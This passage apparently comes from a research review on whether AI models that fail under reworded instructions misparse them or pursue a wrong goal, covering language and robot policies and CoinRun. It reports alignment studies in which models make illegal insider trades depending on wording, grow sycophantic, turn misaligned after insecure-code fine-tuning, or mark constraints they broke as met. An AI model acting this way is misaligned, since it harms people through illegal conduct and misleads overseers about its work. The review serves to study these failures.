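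Individual answers can change even when the average is stable. When people checked a sample of answers, they found that for 27% of the questions, the model was right under some of the 12 templates and wrong under others.

The judge that scores a model's responses can also add variation. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) varied only the judge's prompt, and the share of DeepSeek V3's responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. A change in a model's measured behavior may therefore be due more to the judge than to the model.

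### Answering from the grammar of a question

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models learn to associate a sentence's grammar with a topic. They describe grammar with syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" has the template adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle. If questions with this template are usually about geography, a model may treat the template as a sign that the answer is a country.

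To control what the models learned, the researchers used facts from a database derived from Wikipedia. Each fact links two names, such as Paris and France, through a relation such as country, genre or place of birth. Each relation had its own neutrally worded template. In the one for countries, the phrase "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" joins the two names. The researchers wrote two versions of each template by hand, used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to produce more, and checked the results. They then fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open model, on 21,606 examples covering places, people, organizations and creative works.

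They tested five kinds of prompt, which are easiest to see with the Paris question:

- Exact: the wording from training.
- Synonym: the same template and meaning ("Whereabouts is Paris situated?").
- Antonym: the same template with a changed meaning ("Where is Paris undefined?").
- Nonsense: the same template filled with random words ("Quickly sit Paris clouded?").
- Paraphrase: the same meaning in a different template ("Can you tell me where to find Paris?").

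The score is how often the model gave the original answer, so a high score is good for synonyms and paraphrases but bad for antonyms and nonsense. The researchers also put each fact into a template from another subject, for example putting a country fact into the template for genres. Each cell shows the score with the fact's own template, then with the borrowed one.

| Prompt | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
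|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 93%, 42% | 92%, 51% | 94%, 40% |
| Synonym | 91%, 40% | 91%, 43% | 93%, 42% |
| Antonym | 90%, 41% | 90%, 49% | 93%, 56% |
| Nonsense | 24%, 25% | 22%, 27% | 13%, 24% |
| Paraphrase | 53%, 44% | 75%, 63% | 84%, 50% |

In the antonym row, the models behaved like a robot that picks up the ketchup when asked for the milk. The prompt's meaning changed, but they gave the familiar answer at least 90% of the time. "France" looks like a sensible reply, so a reader who saw only the answers would not notice the mistake. The models hadn't simply memorized that Paris goes with France, because they gave the familiar answer much less often with a borrowed template.

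The nonsense row fits the paper's explanation less well. By the researchers' criteria, a model that relies on templates should score high with both antonyms and nonsense, and one that relies on particular words should score low with both. These models scored high with antonyms but low with nonsense, so they probably used the template together with some of the words.

It also made sense for the models to use the template, because it was one of the few signs in the training data of which answer the researchers wanted. The neutral wording doesn't specify a relation, and Paris is associated with both France and Victor Hugo. A model that doesn't answer "France" after a genre template may have learned exactly the pattern in its training examples.

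Shaib and colleagues tested models already in use on templates from FlanV2, a public collection of training instructions. They counted a combination of question and template as familiar to a model if the model answered correctly with the exact wording, and as unfamiliar otherwise. They then replaced words with synonyms and measured accuracy again. On a tweet sentiment task, OLMo-2-7B scored 85% on familiar combinations and 48% on unfamiliar ones after the rewording. GPT-4o-mini scored 100% and 44%, GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% on both.

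This way of sorting would produce a gap even if grammar played no part. Suppose half of the combinations are easy, with a 90% chance of a correct answer each time, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. Among those that the model first gets right, three quarters are easy, so it will get 75% right on a second try. Among those it first gets wrong, only one in eight is easy, so it will get 37.5% right. That gap is as large as OLMo's. (The study also dropped questions that a model answered correctly with every template, which this example leaves out.)

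Another result is hard to explain by grammar. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-4o scored 89% on familiar combinations when the instruction contained antonyms or nonsense, but 44% when it contained synonyms. The sentences themselves may have revealed the task, much as a LIBERO-Object scene does. Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they couldn't confirm that those models were trained on FlanV2. They also didn't test reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering.

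### Reworded alignment tests

Alignment tests measure what a model chooses to do, so they bear more directly on its goals than factual tests, which measure whether it answers correctly. In *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025) reworded an insider-trading scenario that Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues published in 2024. The model plays a trading agent whose company is at risk of bankruptcy. A colleague passes on a tip about an unannounced merger and adds that management would be unhappy if anyone discovered a trade based on it. The violation rate is the share of runs in which the model makes the illegal trade.

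Henselmans and Prinzhorn made nine kinds of changes, with four versions of each. Some changed only names or punctuation, while others rewrote the whole scenario. They ran each of the 36 versions 300 times on seven models. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B always refused to trade on the tip. Of the other four models (Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3.1, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3-235B), three went from 0% violations under one version to between 70% and 88% under another. Even the company's name affected Llama, which broke the law in 43.0% of runs at "Meridian Partners" and 88.3% at "Phoenix Asset Management".

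The researchers conclude that the inconsistent models match patterns rather than apply values and are unfit for moral decisions. In a follow-up from the same foundation, *Published Safety Prompts May Create Evaluation Blind Spots*, they tested 200 more versions, 50 in each of four length groups. Llama 3.3 made the illegal trade in more than 85% of runs with the published prompt, but in about 1% with much shorter versions. The researchers argue that the model must understand the rule because it refuses so often with other versions, and that the published prompt has come to trigger bad behavior, possibly through training data.

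A model's refusal of a short version is weak evidence that it understands the long one, because a much shorter prompt may leave out some of the pressure that makes the trade tempting. Violations were also more common with reworded prompts of about the same length as the original, which a trigger tied to the exact published words wouldn't explain.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) gives a clearer example of behavior that depends on resemblance to training text, because its researchers knew the fine-tuning data. They studied versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned to write insecure code. These models gave more misaligned answers to general questions when the questions were formatted like the training prompts. Models fine-tuned on secure code stayed aligned in the same formats, so the format alone didn't cause the misalignment.

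Another team spent five days in 2026 on a broader but much smaller experiment. They applied 26 variations to seven prompts from tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and tried them on 14 models. They expected deeper changes to have larger effects and more capable models to be less affected, but found no clear trend of either kind. Presenting a request as hypothetical did consistently increase sycophancy, especially in weaker models, though that arguably changes the request. The team concluded that wording can sometimes matter in ways they couldn't predict, and that testers should use more varied prompts.

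### Chance, a new reading or a new goal

Chance can't explain the effect of the company's name. With 300 runs, an estimate near 50% is usually within about 6 points of the true rate, and the two names differed by 45 points. Results also varied much less when the original scenario was repeated six times than when it was reworded. Chance could explain differences in the five-day project, which ran each variation only four times per model. A model that lies half the time would give four identical results in one out of eight sets of four runs.

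The full rewrites may well have changed how the models read the prompt. In one, the tip comes from "a contact" instead of "a reliable source", and the announcement is due "tomorrow". A trader could reasonably care about both details. In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), auditors rate whether paired prompts are equivalent and mark pairs down for differences in scope, audience or relevant names. The change of company name should pass such a check, because neither name affects whether the trade is legal.

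Even so, the name could change how Llama interprets the scenario. "Phoenix", for example, might make it seem more like a story about a desperate company. The model could then have the same aim under both names, such as continuing the text plausibly, but reach different endings. Researchers also can't infer a single goal from the violation rate, since Llama sometimes made the trade and sometimes refused under the same wording. To show that the wording changed the goal, they would need evidence that the model interpreted both versions the same way.

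### Sensitivity and scale

Early results didn't show fewer wording failures in larger models, although larger models should have fewer if most of these failures come from weak parsing. *Evaluating the Zero-Shot Robustness of Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2023) compared instructions from models' training data with new ones written by graduate students. The new instructions lowered average scores by 2.2 to 5.6 points in five models. In Google's Flan-T5 family, the gap didn't shrink between 80 million and 11 billion parameters.

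The 11-billion-parameter model did better, on average, with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with a new instruction for the right one. A learned goal tied to specific wording would explain this. But the wrong instruction called for the same answer format, so the model may have inferred the task from the question. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a similar trend in Llama 2, where the standard deviation across prompts rose from 0.133 at 7 billion parameters to 0.156 at 70 billion, while average performance improved.

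Newer evidence is more favorable to scale. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, tested 50 open models and found that larger ones were less sensitive than smaller ones in the same family. Instruction tuning and worked examples in the prompt also helped. They measured how combinations of words push the model toward the right answer. For the idiom "green hand", which means a beginner, the combined effect is

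I = v(green, hand) − v(green) − v(hand) + v(neither)

Here v is the log-odds of the right answer when the model sees only the listed words, with the rest masked. If a combination's normalized effect is a under one prompt template and b under another, their difference is

2|a − b| / (|a| + |b|)

The measure of change is 0 if the effects are equal and 2 if they have opposite signs. The average ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for Mistral-7B, so even the most stable model was closer to the maximum than to zero. Most of the important combinations changed substantially even when the answer stayed the same. Matching answers therefore don't prove that the model processed two prompts in the same way. However, masking words creates odd inputs, which may exaggerate the instability.

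Model size isn't the only factor in sensitivity to wording. *SyPS* (2026) measured how much social cues in a prompt affect sycophancy. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, was the least sensitive, but models with 7 to 14 billion differed widely from one another. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) tested 12,000 instructions in 11 versions each and found that scores varied less across versions for instructions with higher average scores. Part of that pattern may be a ceiling effect, since scores near the maximum have little room to vary.

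Even if sensitivity to rewording declined with scale, that wouldn't show whether it came from a capability failure or goal misgeneralization. Larger models may parse instructions better, but they may also have trained on more varied wording, which would make them less likely to learn a goal tied to particular wording.

### Asking the model to restate the task

Researchers can ask a language model what an instruction means and compare its answer with what it does. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) did this with seven models and 38 research briefs. Each brief contained five to eight firm constraints, such as a budget limit. Over six turns, the user pressed the model to improve its proposal, with requests such as "Make it more novel". After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model to restate the constraints in a separate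 copy of the conversation, so that the restatement couldn't influence the main conversation.

Every restatement that wasn't cut off by a length limit was at least 80% accurate, but the proposals often departed from the constraints. Kruthof's "knows-but-violates" rate is the share of runs with an accurate restatement but a non-compliant proposal. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the rate ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the rate was higher for every model, ranging from 42.1% to 98.7%.

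The Opus judge classified 91% of the non-compliant runs as only stretching a constraint. But human raters found at least one outright violation in 36.6% of the pressured runs they checked, compared with 7.7% of single-turn runs.

Forgetting doesn't explain the departures from the brief, because it was still in the conversation and the models could repeat it. But they could have copied the constraints without interpreting them, so "knows" is too strong a word for what the test measures. Five of the models departed from a constraint in 282 cases. The final checklist mentioned the constraint in 229 of these and marked it as met in 223. The models may have misjudged their own proposals, which would be a capability failure, or falsely reported compliance. They may also have taken the user's later requests as permission to relax the brief.

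Asking a model about its task can change the behavior that researchers want to explain, so it matters that they ask in a separate copy of the conversation. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) told 13 models to give a certain response to every question, then added fabricated earlier turns in which the assistant had given a different one. In some runs, they also asked the model to predict what it would do next. Making a prediction raised GPT-5.2's rate of following the instruction by 23 points and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 27.

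One of the tested models, Hermes-4 70B, sometimes reasoned correctly about the conflict but then gave the wrong response. Its task was to repeat a fixed phrase, so lack of skill is an unlikely cause. In harder tasks, lack of skill can be the main cause. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes Claude Opus 4.7 correctly working out the structure of a word puzzle, then miscounting by one word in two of three pairs. *RoboFollow* (2026) reports a similar gap between understanding and action in robots. About half of the runs failed even when the robot's vision-language part had correctly answered a question about the scene.

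A correct restatement followed by wrong behavior is therefore evidence against a simple parsing failure, but it doesn't establish a wrong goal. The type of error matters too:

| Restatement of the reworded request | Behavior | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Attempts the right task but makes a mistake | Capability failure in carrying out the task |
| Correct | Competently does another task | A target tied to wording, or a different reading when acting |
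| Wrong | Does the task it restated | Parsing failure |
| Wrong | Does the right task | The restatement is a poor measure of what the model used |

The second row is the closest to goal misgeneralization, but it remains ambiguous because a model may interpret an instruction one way when explaining it and another way when acting on it. Neither Kruthof nor Camassa and Shiller compared a model's restatements of two wordings of the same request. A direct test would give a model both wordings, ask separate copies to explain each one in their own words, and check whether the explanations agree when the behavior differs.

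## What successful repairs reveal about the cause

If a robot fails at "switch on the hot plate" because it can't parse the phrase, better language input alone should restore the task. If its target is tied to the wrong cue, it may need training data in which that cue no longer predicts the right action. A successful repair can therefore be evidence about the cause, but only if the two explanations predict different results:

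odds after the repair = odds before × P(repair works | parsing failure) / P(repair works | wording-keyed target)

Replacing "hot plate" with "stove" before the robot receives the instruction should work whether the robot doesn't know the phrase "hot plate" or looks up the nearest training instruction, because either robot can handle the canonical wording. Success is about equally likely under both explanations (a likelihood ratio of about 1), so it barely changes the odds between them.

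Repairs that don't work can also be informative. Ngo and colleagues point out that measures that usually improve generalization may be useless when the system has the wrong goal, or harmful if they help it pursue that goal more competently. Chen and colleagues report a useless one, in which they gave π0.5 extra reinforcement learning that rewarded success on its training instructions and scenes. Success during this training rose from about 80% to 88%, but success with swapped objects or changed tasks changed by no more than 4 points.

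Fang and colleagues' benchmark of changed instructions hints at the harmful kind. In runs where π0 touched the familiar object, it finished the familiar task, which was the wrong one, about 71% of the time. The more capable π0.5 did so about 93% of the time. But π0.5 also completed the requested task more often, and the models differ in many other ways.

### Random coins in 2% of levels

The clearest repair of a wrong goal comes from the CoinRun game, where the agent had learned to run to the right-hand end of each level because the coin was always there. Langosco and colleagues trained new agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the agent missed the coin and ran to the end, and higher percentages helped more. The game and the reward stayed the same, so the link between the coin and the end of the level probably caused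 the original failure.

The researchers put agents that died or got stuck in a separate category. An agent that dies more often reaches the end less often, which would otherwise look like an improvement in its goal. They also calculated how often an agent that ignored the coin would run into it by accident.

Small variations in a target's position during training may not be enough to stop an agent from relying on location. In a maze game, researchers placed a piece of cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner, and the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The targets in LIBERO-Object barely move, so they are more like cheese placed in a small region than like the randomly placed coins.

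Even 2% is not always enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider training in which the true goal and a substitute goal require different behavior in a proportion α of situations. If total reward ranges from 0 to 1, a policy that always pursues the substitute loses at most α on average. Training that stops within ε of the best possible score can therefore leave the substitute in place whenever α ≤ ε. For example, if α = 0.02, training that gets within 0.05 of the best score might never remove it.

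One proposed repair is to train on the situations where the policy has the most regret, which is the best achievable reward minus the reward it gets. A policy within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret is provably also within ε of the best achievable reward on any mix of the same situations. In experiments, existing methods of this type were more robust than ordinary training but sometimes still produced policies that pursued the wrong goal. The approach needs a reliable reward in the unusual situations.

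### Rewriting the instruction

Watts and Cui left the robot's policy unchanged and rewrote its instructions. They scored 5,453 pairs of tasks and phrases, some by success in simulation and others by how closely the robot's planned gripper movements matched a demonstration. A language model then turned the scores into 10 to 20 rules, such as never replacing "plate" with "dish". Before each run, a model rewrote the instruction once according to these rules.

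On twelve tasks not used to develop the rules, π0's success rate rose by 16% to 27% in relative terms. It started at only 23% to 26%, so the gain was about 4 to 6.5 percentage points, and roughly 70% of runs still failed.

Part of the gain came from rewriting in general. The full set of rules raised success by 23% to 29% over a single generic rule on convoluted phrases, but by only 6% to 11% on phrases from ordinary people.

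π0's earlier training on several wordings of each task was worth a 20% relative improvement on natural requests, yet a single word could still change success by 61 points. More varied wording in training evidently helps without removing the problem. The remaining swings may involve words that the extra wordings didn't cover, so they don't rule out a parsing failure.

The same method raised π0.5's success on fine-tuned LIBERO tasks from 93.6% to 97.8%. Changing "hot plate", "hotplate" or "burner" to "stove" raised success by 45 points on the roughly nine test phrases that used those words. This repair can't explain the failure, because "stove" is also the word used in the training instructions.

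Words absent from π0's robot training are more informative. "Pepsi" in lowercase did 39 points better than "soda", although it never appeared in the training instructions. Adding a color raised success by 42 points for an unfamiliar noun ("black keyboard") but lowered it by 22 for a familiar one ("yellow plate"). The color may help the robot find an object with an unfamiliar name, which suggests a parsing problem. When the object is familiar, it may disrupt a learned phrase. π0 could therefore have both faults. The purple eggplant doesn't fit this pattern, because adding the color helped on one task and hurt on another. Watts and Cui leave the cause of the sensitivity open.

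### Changing how the words reach the policy

*Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* describes a deeper change to the language side. Yin and Zhang added T5, a language model that reads only text, alongside VLA-Adapter's Qwen, which reads the instruction together with the camera image. In one version, both models received the instruction. In the full redesign, Qwen always received the sentence "perform the task", so the policy received the actual instruction only through T5.

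| Version of VLA-Adapter | Canonical wording | LIBERO-Para rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.2% | 46.82% |
| T5 added, Qwen still reads the instruction | 97.0% | 47.31% |
| Only T5 reads the instruction | 98.0% | 70.94% |

Adding T5 on its own barely helped. To find out why, the researchers gave the two language models conflicting instructions. Success fell from 47.31% to 5.11% when Qwen received the wrong instruction, but only to 44.0% when T5 did. The policy was hardly using T5's representation of the instruction, even though it was the better one.

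The training data can explain this. Both language models could identify all ten canonical instructions, so the training loss did little to steer the policy toward the one that handles rewording better. The coin and the end of the level were likewise interchangeable during training. The redesign worked by removing the fragile cue, so it fixed more than the parsing.

The quality of the language model still matters. Yin and Zhang also built a small robot model, ParaVLA, that processes words and images separately. With T5 as its language model, ParaVLA succeeded in 92% of runs with the canonical wording and 91% with mild rewordings. When they replaced T5 with the language part of another vision-language model, success fell to 85% with the canonical wording and 41% with mild rewordings.

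Retraining probably doesn't explain VLA-Adapter's gain, because the policy normally trains from scratch and none of the versions trained on reworded instructions. But each version was trained only once, so the effect of chance during training is unknown.

The repair also doesn't show where the original fault was. Replacing the features entering VLA-Adapter's last block had almost fully restored its movements. But when the researchers retrained only that block to use T5, the robot succeeded with 34% of mild rewordings, compared with 56% for the original model and 75% after retraining the whole policy.

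The same repair raised SmolVLA's score on LIBERO-Para from 4.47% to 49.12% when the researchers fed in T5's output early enough to interact with the image, but to only 13.49% when they fed it in later. π0.5 improved only from 73.60% to 75.59%. Its own language component already handled most rewordings, and giving T5 the wrong instruction had little effect on it.

None of these results shows that the repaired robot connects the words with the stove itself, because a lookup policy with a better measure of similarity would improve in the same way.

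### The same instruction in different scenes

Chen and colleagues worked on the target side. They built training pairs in which the instruction stays the same but the scene requires a different movement. They mirrored or shifted the objects in a LIBERO demonstration, transformed the path of the robot's hand to match, and replayed it in the simulator. They kept only the replays that succeeded. Each training update can then include both members of a pair:

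L_pair = L(s, ℓ, a) + L(s′, ℓ, a′)

Here L is the ordinary imitation loss, ℓ is the shared instruction, and s and s′ are scenes that require the movements a and a′. The table shows π0.5's average success over four LIBERO suites.

| Test | Original data | New scenes added | New scenes, trained in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical task | 95% | 95% | 96% |
| Reworded instruction | 94% | 94% | 95% |
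| Swapped object positions | 36% | 56% | 59% |
| Changed task | 21% | 30% | 28% |

All three versions used the same frozen language model, number of training steps and number of examples per update, and each figure is an average of three training runs. The gain with swapped objects therefore can't come from better parsing by the language model or from longer training. Most of the gain came from the new scenes, and about 3 points came from training on them in pairs.

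The new scenes barely affected the robot's performance on reworded instructions, but these rewordings were mild and the robot already handled them well. The test doesn't show whether the same repair would help with "hot plate".

Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison on a real robot arm, training each model on 400 demonstrations. The ordinary model was trained on one table layout, and the others on four. With objects in new positions, the ordinary model succeeded in 3 of 40 runs. The model trained on four layouts succeeded in 30, or 35 when it was also trained in pairs. Every model had the same number of demonstrations, so the amount of data can't explain the difference.

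But training on four layouts also teaches the arm to reach more places, so this repair could have fixed a capability failure. Another test controls for that better. The researchers swapped two cans, so that each stood where the ordinary model had seen the other in 100 demonstrations. The model had learned to reach both places, yet it picked up the right can in only 4 of 20 runs. A model trained in pairs, without the swapped layout, succeeded in all 20.

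The researchers first mirrored the LIBERO-Object scenes from front to back, and success on the ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%. The mirrored scenes required different movements but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image, so the robot could no longer rely on the instruction alone and had no clear visual cue to use instead. Mirroring from left to right kept success at 93%. Changing the required movement helps only if the robot can see which movement the scene requires.

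A visible difference was not enough either. In these early runs on a single suite, the left-right version succeeded in only 1% of trials with swapped objects. The large improvement came later, when the model trained on all four suites.

The repair also helped with changes to the destination but not to the object's name. When the researchers changed the destination in LIBERO-Spatial, the original π0.5 still put the bowl at the old one in 29 of 30 runs, while the repaired model did so in 3. When they changed the object's name, both models still usually picked up the bowl. The repaired model's training data paired the same destination words with different locations, but the robot still had no need to use the object's name. This fits the idea that a robot learns to use a word only when it needs that word to do its training tasks. The two models also differed in which parts had been fine-tuned,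 so the new scenes may not explain the whole difference.

Some failures changed type. In the human-labeled LIBERO-Goal runs, familiar but wrong behavior fell from 82.5% to 60.8%, while collapse rose from 5.0% to 12.5%. Stopping a model from repeating a familiar behavior doesn't always make it able to do the requested task.

Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, tried the reverse arrangement, in which the scene stays the same but different instructions require different movements. A vision-language model suggested other things the robot could have done at points in its recorded paths, and a simpler policy produced short movements to match. Their argument uses a lower bound on how much the instruction ℓ reveals about the movement a once the robot has seen the scene o:

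I(a; ℓ | o) ≥ H(c | o) − H(c | ℓ, o)

Here c is a basic command such as "turn left". If four commands are equally likely in a scene and the instruction always determines which one is right, the bound is 2 bits. If the scene allows only one command, the bound is zero. Models trained with the added examples did 27% better than models trained without them, both in navigation and in picking up and placing objects. But the method adds new wording and new movements together, so we can't tell from its success whether the original problem was a parsing failure or a wrong target. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the wording fixed.

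### Amplifying the effect of the instruction

Fang and colleagues tried to strengthen whatever effect the instruction already has. Their method plans one movement with the instruction and one without it, then exaggerates the difference:

a_guided = a_without + ω(a_with − a_without)

Suppose the ketchup is at 0 centimeters and the milk is at 10. The robot plans to reach to 0 without an instruction and to 4 when asked for the milk. Setting ω to 1.5 moves the plan to 6, and setting it to 2.5 moves the plan to 10. If the instruction has no effect, both plans reach to 0 and no value of ω helps. If the robot already plans to reach to 10 when asked for the milk, setting ω to 1.5 sends its hand past the milk, to 15. Fang and colleagues found that too much guidance made movements less accurate.

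The simplest version uses the same model for both plans and needs no training. It raised the share of runs in which π0.5 touched the requested object from 30.8% to 40.5%. This suggests that the instruction's words were already shifting some plans toward the requested object, but too weakly. A complete failure to parse the instruction is therefore unlikely to explain those runs.

A stronger version trains a separate model to plan without instructions:

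| Model | Completed requested task, before and after | Completed familiar task, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4%, 2.1% | 78.6%, 41.0% |
| π0 | 9.6%, 10.4% | 45.0%, 25.8% |
| π0.5 | 13.2%, 21.7% | 60.9%, 36.2% |

Guidance often stopped a model from completing the wrong task without getting it to complete the right one. π0.5 completed the familiar task 24.7 points less often, but the requested task only 8.5 points more often. Guidance may have worked partly by disrupting the model's behavior, and even after guidance π0.5 completed the familiar task more often than the requested one.

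Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 with some instructions randomly removed, then applied guidance. The resulting model completed the familiar task in 86.5% of CF-Spatial runs, compared with 56.9% for the ordinary model. Making the instructions less useful in training seems to have strengthened the model's habit of doing the familiar task.

On a real robot, Fang and colleagues combined guidance with zero, one or two demonstrations of each of four less familiar tasks. With no demonstrations, the robot succeeded in 3 of 40 runs without guidance and 8 with it, and all eight of those successes came from one task. With one demonstration per task, it succeeded in 8 runs without guidance and 20 with it. With two, it succeeded in 22 and 30. Fang and colleagues accept that guidance can't create a missing skill, so a failed repair of this kind could mean that the robot lacked the skill, that the words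 had no effect on its plan, or both.

### What the comparisons control for

| Comparison | What it makes unlikely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed rewriting rules or one generic rule | Any tidier sentence would have worked as well | Whether the new words help parsing or match a learned phrase |
| T5 with or without the instruction to Qwen | Adding a language model is enough | Whether the robot connects the words with objects |
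| Four layouts or one, with 400 demonstrations each | The gain came from more data | Whether the robot mainly learned new reaches |
| Exchanged cans in places the arm already knew | The arm couldn't reach the target | Whether the same repair helps with new wording |
| Guidance without training | The model learned new words or skills | Whether guidance redirected the robot or only disrupted its habit |

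None of these studies tested the two kinds of repair both separately and together. Yin and Zhang tested difficult rewordings without moving the objects, while Chen and colleagues moved the objects but used mild rewordings. A fuller experiment would train four models: one with a better language pathway, one with paired scenes, one with both and one with neither. It would then test each model on new object names and on swapped objects. If paired scenes with no new wording also improved success with "hot plate", a parsing failure would be a poor explanation for the original error. If only the language pathway helped, the result would fit either a parsing failure or a lookup with a poor measure of similarity, and the researchers would still need to give the model instructions for tasks outside the training set.
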